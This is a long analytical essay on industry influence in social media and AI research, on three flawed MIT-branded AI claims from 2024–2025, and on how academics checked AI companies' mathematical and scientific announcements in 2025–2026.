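Acknowledgements show only what authors choose to mention, so Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for ties that had been left out. They took 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and four companies that own social media platforms: Meta, Google, Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) and X. They counted funding, employment or joint research with company staff as a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three to five years.

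The team found company ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. About six in ten of the papers with ties therefore did not disclose them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. The true figures are probably higher, because when the team checked public records against journal editors' CVs, the records covered only 14% of the years in which the editors received company money.

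The definition of a tie is broad. The most common kind was joint research, and a tie to any of the four companies counted, even if the paper was about another company's platform. One author with a tie was enough to classify the whole paper as tied, so one paper in two could have a tie even though only 21% of authors did. If each of four authors has an independent 21% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.79⁴, or about 61%. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

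Some of these people also help decide what journals publish. Of the 80 academics who edited papers in the sample, 34% had a tie, and they handled about a third of the papers with academic editors. The published papers disclosed none of these editorial ties. About 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named also had ties. Assuming anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate, the team estimated that only about one paper in five had no ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. This estimate is rougher than the 49%, since reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

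On average, papers with company ties got about twice as much attention as papers without them. Other researchers cited them more, policy documents and Wikipedia referred to them more, and they drew more news coverage and social media posts. Brennen and colleagues found that in Britain and the United States, AI professors with company jobs were also far more prominent in the news than other AI professors.

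Papers with ties to technology companies were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms work. Research on sharing draws attention to users' choices, while research on platforms is more likely to reveal harm from a company's design. This pattern fits the suspicion that company money steers research away from the companies' products. The researchers say their data cannot show whether companies changed scientists' priorities or chose scientists whose priorities already suited them.

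West and co-author Carl Bergstrom belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft, and West was named on a Meta grant in 2018. The paper discloses both ties. The team has withheld its list of authors and their ties to avoid identifying individuals, so outsiders cannot check the classifications directly.

The findings matter for AI because Google, Meta and Microsoft are also leading AI developers, and because outside researchers in both fields depend on companies for things they cannot easily get elsewhere. There have been complaints about disclosure in AI research too, and the MIT paper on ransomware has been accused of leaving out ties. But the comparison is weak in some respects. Anyone can download and test an open-weight AI model, while only a platform can run a large experiment on its own users. Much AI research aims to build better systems rather than to find out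 whether a sponsor's product harms people, so sponsors have less reason to fear its conclusions. The 49% figure is also not an estimate for AI, because the 295 papers come from a few prestigious general journals, while AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with their own disclosure customs.

### Ability, resources or influence

Company-funded AI papers and social media papers with industry ties both get more attention than others. This may be because companies pick able researchers who would have been widely cited anyway. In the social media sample, authors with six or more papers in the top journals almost always had a company tie. Ties may help scientists publish, or companies may seek out scientists who publish a lot. A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar beforehand, so a later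 gap in citations would probably be an effect of the grant.

Companies also provide resources that make research more useful or more convincing. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a programming tool for machine learning that Meta created. The tool's usefulness is enough to explain why thousands of researchers use it and cite the paper that introduced it. Company-funded papers were concentrated in computer vision and language processing, which need large amounts of data and computing power. In social media research, a company can offer an experiment on millions of users, and editors at top journals favor large samples. The citation studies did not measure gifts of computing power or data, so they cannot separate the effect of these resources from that of money.

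The third explanation is that company support changes what researchers study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten honest scientists study a product with different methods, some of which are less likely to detect harm. If the company funds only the scientists who use those methods, they publish more, win promotion and become editors, and the field moves in the company's favour. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. It happened in heart research, where drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe. This complicates the first explanation, because a company can choose researchers who are able and whose methods also suit it.

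Companies can also influence how a study is designed. Meta researchers once accepted a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1) when reporting benefits to users' well-being. In a later joint study with academics on the 2020 US election, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using a Meta platform. The p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after a correction for the number of tests, and the team treated the result as not significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that studies reporting benefits had not faced the same standard.

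According to the argument that companies have captured AI research, companies control the data, computing power and jobs that researchers need, so researchers come to ask the questions that companies find interesting, even if companies don't dictate any findings. The clearest examples of direct pressure come from inside companies. Abdalla and Abdalla note that leaked documents showed Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone", and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. University professors have more freedom than company employees, and the evidence that companies influence them is less direct.

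Public money is also much more common than the word "capture" implies. In the conference data, public and non-profit bodies funded about 51% of papers and companies about 10%. Even if the true company share were twice as large, most funded papers would still have had other support. Ability and resources could account for the whole citation gap in AI. The best evidence that companies affect the choice of topics comes from social media research, but selection may explain that evidence too. Capture is plausible for some topics, particularly harms that researchers can study only with a company's data, but the evidence does not establish it for university AI research in general.

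### Remedies and objections

Fuller disclosure is the easiest remedy. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post a complete funding history online, which would also have filled many of the gaps in their own data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals ask authors, editors and reviewers about ties several times during publication, keep the answers in a shared database and penalize people who hide ties, possibly by retracting their papers. However, retracting a sound paper over a missing disclosure would deprive readers of good evidence, and many omissions seem to be honest mistakes. Some social media researchers acknowledged company funding and then declared no competing interests, apparently because they thought the money was irrelevant.

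Disclosure also leaves the funding unchanged. If companies support only convenient topics, researchers will still neglect the inconvenient ones, even if they all fully disclose their ties. For this reason, Abdalla and Abdalla suggest moving at least AI ethics out of computer science departments and away from Big Tech money. They accept that this has a drawback, because critics often need access to systems that companies treat as trade secrets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose a complete separation because working with companies gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps their findings reach products.

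Another proposal is to register studies publicly before they start, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. A registry makes it harder to bury a disappointing result or change the question after seeing the data. But a company can run a study privately, look at the result and only then register a version of it with academic partners. Researchers can also depart from a registered plan. One paper from the 2020 election project disclosed about three dozen such departures, and it later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study. Registration may be harder for independent researchers than for companies, because independent researchers often reanalyse existing data, and some advocates of registration consider it unsuitable for that. An AI team may also run hundreds of small experiments in a week, and registering each one would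 be impractical.

Laws could give researchers access to data without a company's permission. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to share some data with researchers, though it is too early to say how well this works. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also suggest making companies publish their internal research after a set time. They acknowledge that companies might then do less research on harm, and suggest requiring companies at least to reveal which experiments they had run.

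More public funding would be the most direct way to reduce universities' dependence on companies. Gnewuch and Ruas want governments to provide computing power and data as well as grants, so that researchers can choose whether to work with industry. The obstacle is cost. Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast the $43.8 billion that Meta spent on research and development in 2024 with the $267 million that the US government spent on grants for misinformation research over four years. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since Meta's total covers all its products, but no government grant programme is likely to match the companies' spending on AI. Governments also have their own interests in the research they fund. The US Navy promoted the perceptron it was paying for, and the Canadian government promoted its AI superclusters. A professor who depends on a ministry for grants may hesitate to criticise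 the ministry's own AI projects.

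## Three AI claims that spread under MIT's name, 2024–2025

A university's name can help a claim about AI spread widely, whoever paid for the work. In 2024 and 2025, three such claims reached the news under the name of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The first, that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, came from a paper co-written by a security company. The second, that 95% of companies got no return from generative AI, came from a report by an MIT project that promotes its own technology for AI agents. The third, that an AI tool helped scientists discover 44% more new materials, came from a paper that a doctoral student wrote alone, and there is no sign that a company promoted it.

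### How the ransomware paper reached 80%

In April 2025 Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at MIT's business school, released *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper on ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Michael Siegel directs the centre and Sander Zeijlemaker is a research affiliate there. The other two authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, worked for Safe Security, a company that sells software for measuring cyber risk.

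The exact figure was 80.83%. The paper attributes 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks to criminal groups that use AI. The team counted every attack by such a group as AI-driven, whether or not anyone had used AI in that attack.

Siegel and colleagues did not explain how they decided that a group used AI. They gave a footnote for each of the eight groups they counted, but most of the footnotes offer little support. The table lists the ten groups that the paper elsewhere calls "AI associated", with the attacks it records for each in 2024.

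| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source the paper gives for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | None (not counted in the 80.83%) |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | None (not counted in the 80.83%) |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
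| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping the group |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on a single attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report calling the group AI-powered |
| Total | 2,811 | |

Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the government advisories mentions AI. The report relies on those advisories for four groups, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or about three-quarters. Only the FunkSec footnote cites a title that describes AI already in use, and FunkSec carried out 74 attacks, about 3% of the total.

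The paper also presents 2,811 as all recorded ransomware events, but that number is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by the ten groups in the table. The 80.83% is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, all of which the paper had already linked to AI. Counting the other two, Play and Medusa, would have made the figure 100%. The paper states elsewhere that the ten groups caused almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, there were about 3,500 attacks in all (2,811 ÷ 0.8), and the eight groups caused about 65% of them. Even that would be the share of attacks by groups with some alleged link to AI, not the share of attacks that used it.

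The paper also wrongly describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered. Both spread by following fixed instructions that copied them from one computer to the next.

### Safe Security's interest

Siegel and colleagues advised companies to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells, and cited one of the company's web pages in support. The company also contributed to the data. Its marketing article *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* describes a set of ransomware incidents that the company keeps in its "Threat Center", a feature of its product. The paper had attributed 80.83% of attacks to groups that use AI, but the article made the stronger claim that AI was "automating over 80% of ransomware operations". The article ended by inviting readers to schedule a demonstration.

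The title page shows that two of the authors worked for Safe Security. Siegel is also listed as a member on the company's *Technical Advisory Board* page, but the paper does not disclose this post or state who paid for the research. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that Safe Security funded the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. That description is less precise than the company's own page, which lists only Siegel with an MIT post. He is a research scientist, not a professor, and the board advises the company but does not run it.

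According to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Join Us* page, member companies provide most of the centre's research funding. Ordinary members pay $45,000 a year, or $35,000 if they commit for three years, and may comment on research in progress. For $120,000 a year, a company may also take part in research projects "of mutual interest". It is unclear whether Safe Security was a paying member. The centre is open about this arrangement, and companies that face cyberattacks know things that academics need to know. But a reader who sees "MIT" on a working paper is unlikely to think of the companies that fund the centre.

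### From working paper to headline

Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan promoted the figure before the press did. In *Newsletter #59* (2025), the centre announced that its researchers "were able to determine" that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks, and printed a photograph of Siegel, Zeijlemaker and Baxi at its conference. MIT Sloan's website then ran an article about the work, quoting Siegel.

Trade sites repeated the statistic in September. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that it "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* inverted the figure, which made it sound as if somebody had examined the remaining fifth and found no AI. Neither article quoted an outside expert, and both reused Siegel's remarks from the MIT Sloan article, including one about attackers needing only a single way in. The MIT Sloan article worked as an information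 subsidy, with a number, a quotable expert and three pieces of advice ready to copy.

Headlines gradually stopped mentioning Safe Security. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, named the company in the text, but the headline credited the finding only to the business school. Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says* credited it to the whole university. Many readers would have discounted the figure if it had been credited to Safe Security, which sells protection against cyberattacks.

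These reporters mostly repeated what the paper said, so coders using the Cardiff group's method would have found little exaggeration in their stories.

### Criticism and withdrawal

At the end of October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont attacked the paper on Mastodon. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes him calling it "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense". Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, said that they did not use AI and that the paper gave no evidence that they did. He pointed out that it even described Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping WannaCry in 2017, said he had laughed at the title and even harder at the methodology.

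Gooding published an account of the criticism on 30 October, and by the next day MIT had replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

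MIT Sloan also rewrote its article and retitled it *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Church's new version keeps Siegel's quotations and the advice. According to an editor's note, the article no longer refers to "a working paper that is being updated following recent reviews". The note does not name the paper or mention the 80% figure, so a reader who remembers the claim would not learn from the note that it was unsound.

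The blog post *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that TechRadar writer Efosa Udinmwen reported both the claim and its correction. The second article said that "several outlets" had cited the paper but didn't mention that TechRadar was one of them, and the first article didn't link to the second.

No revised version followed quickly. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), covering the last quarter of the year, mentioned neither the withdrawal nor a new version. *Newsletter #62* (2026) did not include a revised version in its section on new research, but it announced a €700,000 grant, shared with the University of Twente and the Disem Institute, for a project to distinguish AI-driven malware from conventional malware. The original paper needed a method for doing this before it could estimate any percentage.

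### What was known about AI and ransomware

The critics were right about the paper, but criminals were using AI. Gooding, who writes for a software security company and so also has a commercial interest in the subject, contrasts the paper with the 2025 threat report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA described AI-written phishing emails, cloned voices and tools that sift stolen data for promising victims. Researchers had also built AI malware in laboratories, but the evidence from real ransomware attacks pointed mostly to stolen passwords and unpatched software. *Beyond the Hype*, by the think tank RUSI, similarly found that AI made some steps of a ransomware operation more productive but had not changed the business model.

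Beaumont overstated the opposite case when he wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing," and his claim soon went out of date. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed an attack, which it called JADEPUFFER, carried out by an AI agent. When a login failed, the agent worked out why and had an alternative running in 31 seconds, without human help, according to SoftwareSeni's *AI powered cybersecurity and the offence defence arms race*. But an attack in 2026 is not evidence about attacks in 2024, so the working paper was still hype when it appeared.

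### The report that 95% of companies got nothing

Discouraging claims about AI can spread the same way. In July 2025 Aditya Challapally, Chris Pease, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari published *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab. They wrote that companies had spent $30–40 billion on generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return".

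The 5% success figure comes from a count of how far organisations had got with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and with tools built or adapted for a particular task.

| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 80% of organisations | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The headline figure uses only the bottom right-hand number, which is a share of all organisations, including the 80% that had never piloted a task-specific tool. Among those that had, one in four succeeded (5 ÷ 20). For general-purpose chatbots, the rate was four in five (40 ÷ 50). The headline that 95% of pilots failed therefore misstates the report's data, although the report's wording encouraged the mistake by switching between "organizations" and "pilots" when describing the 95%.

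The report also counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives said it had brought a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. An organisation that had not measured its gains could therefore be grouped with one that had found none. The report found that employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, but the benefit of that use would rarely appear as a return on an official project.

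Another of the report's findings is hard to reconcile with a 5% success rate. Tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools that companies built themselves. These rates must be calculated from a different set of projects than the 95% figure, perhaps only those that had already made some progress.

The evidence consisted of interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. People who attend such conferences are not a random sample of managers. The report described its figures as "directionally accurate" and based on individual interviews, not company accounts.

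*Fortune* reported the finding on 18 August under the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". It gave the sample as 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and 300 public deployments. The published report has the same number of deployments, but just over a third as many interviews and less than half as many survey respondents, who were senior leaders rather than employees. The article did not explain the larger numbers, which may have come from the researchers or from another version of the report. Many outlets repeated the 95% figure, usually crediting MIT.

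The next day the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by about 1.5%. The chipmaker Nvidia lost about 3.5% and the software company Palantir more than 9%. Financial reporters named the MIT report as one cause, along with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had told journalists a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI. Investors were also waiting for a speech on interest rates by the chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Nasdaq rose by almost 2% on the Friday he gave it. One day's prices are not enough to separate these influences, but the report probably gave nervous investors an easily quoted reason to sell.

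Project NANDA had a stake in the diagnosis because it develops protocols, or shared technical rules, that would let AI agents built by different companies find each other and work together. Challapally and colleagues blamed most failures on tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to their users. They recommended agents that can learn and named NANDA among the protocols that would connect them. They went from a gloomy number to a hopeful conclusion about the kind of technology the project was building. This does not make the diagnosis wrong, since many users did complain that AI tools forgot everything between sessions. But readers would miss the project's stake if they assumed that only optimistic claims about AI serve somebody's interests.

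### The materials preprint

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment at the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. According to the preprint, the company gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed new materials, with different teams receiving it at different times in random order. The tool reportedly increased the number of materials discovered by 44%, patent filings by 39%, and new product prototypes by 17%.

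Economists had good reason to be interested in a randomised experiment on invention, since most experiments on AI at work had measured routine jobs such as writing and customer support. The paper also reported a striking difference between scientists. The best almost doubled their output because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing, while the bottom third gained little. It also reported that 82% of the scientists said they enjoyed their work less.

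The *Wall Street Journal* profiled Toner-Rodgers in December. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT professor who had just shared the Nobel prize in economics, told the newspaper that the work was "fantastic". His colleague David Autor said he had been "floored". Acemoglu was known for predicting that AI would add little to economic growth, so his praise was hard to dismiss as boosterism. *Nature* covered the preprint in its news pages, and official bodies cited it before any journal had accepted it.

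In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor. He questioned how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. The professors could not answer his questions and went to the university, which conducted a confidential review.

MIT announced on 16 May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper, to withdraw it. It also said he was no longer at the university. Acemoglu and Autor publicly disowned the findings as well. MIT cited student privacy law and did not publish its review, so outsiders do not know exactly what it found wrong with the data.

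AI companies could quote the preprint as independent evidence that their technology speeds up science, without having to pay for it. AI tools may well raise the output of materials laboratories by 44% or more, but now that the preprint has been discredited, its experiment cannot be used to show this.

### Who found the faults, and when

| | Ransomware paper | NANDA report | Materials preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
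| Authors | Two from MIT Sloan, two from Safe Security | Four, for Project NANDA | One doctoral student |
| Money or interest behind it | Safe Security, reported to have funded the work | NANDA's own agent protocols; no outside sponsor known | No company known |
| Claim | AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | 95% of organisations get no return on generative AI | AI tool led to 44% more new materials |
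| Coverage | Trade press | Business and general press worldwide | *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature*, official reports |
| Who found the fault | Outside security researchers | Outside readers of the report | A computer scientist, then MIT |
| Time to correction | Over six months from release, seven weeks from the September coverage | Objections within days; no withdrawal known | Six months from posting, four from the first complaint |

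The delays depended largely on what outsiders could check. Beaumont and Hutchins tracked ransomware groups professionally and could compare the paper with their own records, so it lasted only a day or two after they criticized it. Anyone could find the weakness in the NANDA figure by reading as far as the chart. Nobody outside could inspect the materials data, because the company was anonymous and its records were confidential. Economists often accept such terms, since few companies would otherwise give them access. The doubts came from someone who knew enough about materials to find the results implausible.

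MIT's name helped each claim spread in a different way. In the ransomware case, the claim carried MIT's name instead of a vendor's. In the NANDA case, the name made one project's small survey look like the university's verdict, though MIT does not review or endorse every report its staff and students publish. In the preprint case, it gave a young researcher access to two of the world's best-known economists, whose praise gave reporters a reason not to consult a materials scientist.

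MIT's name also invited harsher criticism. A vendor's report with the same 80% figure might have attracted less scorn, and Beaumont wrote that MIT should be "deeply ashamed". MIT responded very differently to the two papers it disowned. It named the student's paper and published a plain verdict on it, but for the ransomware paper, whose lead author directs an MIT research centre, it offered a note about an update. The student's case was more serious, because it raised doubts about whether the data were genuine, while the ransomware paper had a careless definition and a mistaken total. Even so, MIT gave its clearest correction in the case where no company was involved and the person responsible had the least standing in the university.

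## AI companies' scientific announcements and the academics who check them, 2025–2026

The three MIT claims carried a university's name, and since late 2025 AI companies have announced scientific results under their own names too, in posts by their staff and on their own websites. Academics have mostly responded by checking the work, explaining it or arguing about who deserves the credit. Anyone can look up a published paper and a specialist can test a published proof, but nobody outside a company can test a method it keeps secret.

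### The Erdős posts of October 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for solving some of them. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, mainly for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). He marked each problem as open or solved.

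On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro, one of the company's models, was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that somebody else had solved it 20 years earlier. Others then made larger claims, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) recounts. The mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

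Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that he hadn't known about, and "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. Demis Hassabis of the rival company Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

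The Cardiff group's method of comparing successive versions of a claim shows that the exaggeration happened before journalists were involved. Bloom's website listed the Erdős problems as open, and Weil's post falsely called them "previously unsolved". Reporters at *Fortune*, eWeek and the AI news site The Decoder covered the correction as well as the claim, though The Decoder slightly misquoted Bloom, replacing his word with the gentler "misinterpretation". Weil's post was hype even though OpenAI's models solved open Erdős problems the following year.

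The correction took days, compared with six months for the ransomware paper, because everything relevant was public. Bloom, who maintained the list, saw the post, and anyone could read the papers GPT-5 had found.

People with no company behind them also mistook old solutions for new ones, though company publicity explains how loudly OpenAI announced its claim. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced on Bloom's website that he and his friend Liam Price had used an AI model to solve problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported new solutions to four problems separately from forgotten solutions to nine more.

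### Experts invited in advance

By then companies had noticed that they could test their models on Bloom's list. The research group Epoch AI calls the list an informal benchmark. When Epoch launched a more formal version, 652 of the list's 1,217 problems were still unsolved.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. It concerns the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grew only slightly faster than n, eventually falling below n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above 0. For one fixed δ above 0, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many values of n.

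This time OpenAI announced the result and the outside check together. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that the company gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), with a shorter version of the proof that they had worked through themselves. Tim Gowers of Cambridge, also one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the AI's paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

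OpenAI had solicited the companion paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Reporters thus received a proof, an explanation and quotable praise from eminent mathematicians on the same day, an unusually complete information subsidy. OpenAI also chose which mathematicians to ask. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the proof "a really impressive piece of work". Two months later, on the day he received the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, he announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI.

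OpenAI published the proof, so readers can check the result without relying on any of these people. Other teams have translated it into Lean, a computer language in which a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a translation of 14,831 lines, and a separate project used about 33,000. Both translations take two older theorems as given, and the first team compared its versions of those theorems with the original sources by hand.

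Publication also let mathematicians build on the result, which they substantially improved within weeks. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. But OpenAI had selected some of the people who judged the work important, though Gowers and Bloom had their own reputations to protect, and Bloom had publicly embarrassed the company seven months earlier.

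### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The system proved that when a smooth external force acts on a smooth flow, the flow can break down, with its velocity growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, but checking a proof does not show who deserves credit for it.

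OpenAI also said that about 10,000 AI agents working at once had exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the result in 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). The New York Times repeated the 88-hour figure in its headline, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Lean can confirm the theorem, but not the 88 hours or what people at OpenAI knew when they started.

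A dispute arose over what they knew. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked together privately for about a year, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa into how external forces make fluid flows break down. Buckmaster said they had key results on related equations by 15 August. OpenAI said its agents worked from 1 to 5 September, starting after it heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems.

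Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked at Anthropic. Bubeck gives a different account of these private conversations. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to the other research. Even if the agents worked alone, the rumour may have helped OpenAI judge which problems were within reach.

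Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, signed a declaration on 11 September warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics. Ten days later OpenAI announced an outside group to guide how it reviews and communicates mathematical results. *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes the group as independent and gives the pace of progress as the reason for creating it, since OpenAI's model had by then resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The timing suggests that the dispute also played a part.

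Academics had no such influence over the order in which companies made discoveries. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the most classical and compelling of the prize problems.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI tried another way of releasing results on 26 October, when it announced three discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them.

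The physics work included a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The proof settles half of another Millennium problem, but the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, chaired the group that examined the physics, according to the institute's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. The other members of its committee were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Because the proof was written in Lean, they did not need to verify each step, but they did need to check whether the theorem in the file was the one OpenAI had announced.

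Suppose somebody announces a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the file mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Every even number is 1 plus an odd number, so the logic would be valid and Lean would accept the proof. The announcement would still be wrong, because the file would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

The committee found a much subtler problem of this kind. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also concluded that the submission did not properly credit the earlier human work the construction builds on. This finding needed people who knew the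 field, because a proof checker cannot detect a missing acknowledgement.

Some physicists objected that the committee was keeping the material to itself while it worked. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues hoped to release the Lean proof the following week, after checking its definitions. In their statement of 25 November they defended a short delay, arguing that the weak theorem and the missing credit showed why it helps to release a result with an account of what it establishes. But they accepted that a group should not set the rules it applies to others, and wanted physicists to decide on a policy through a professional society. Until then they would stop delaying releases. On 25 November they also published everything else they had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed.

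OpenAI chose whom to approach, which is a reason for caution about any favourable verdict. The company and the institute are also linked through Nathaniel Craig, a permanent member of the Kavli Institute and a visiting scientist at OpenAI. On 15 November OpenAI published his guest post, *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, which discloses both positions in its introduction. Craig was not on the committee, and the committee's public criticism of OpenAI over credit is some evidence that it did not defer to the company.

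The company's greater advantage was the attention experts gave its work. Five distinguished physicists spent a month on its first submission and planned to recruit more experts. They had also offered to examine other people's work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, but only as time allowed and without promising to review every submission.

### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen researchers

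Outsiders have less evidence for checking claims in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

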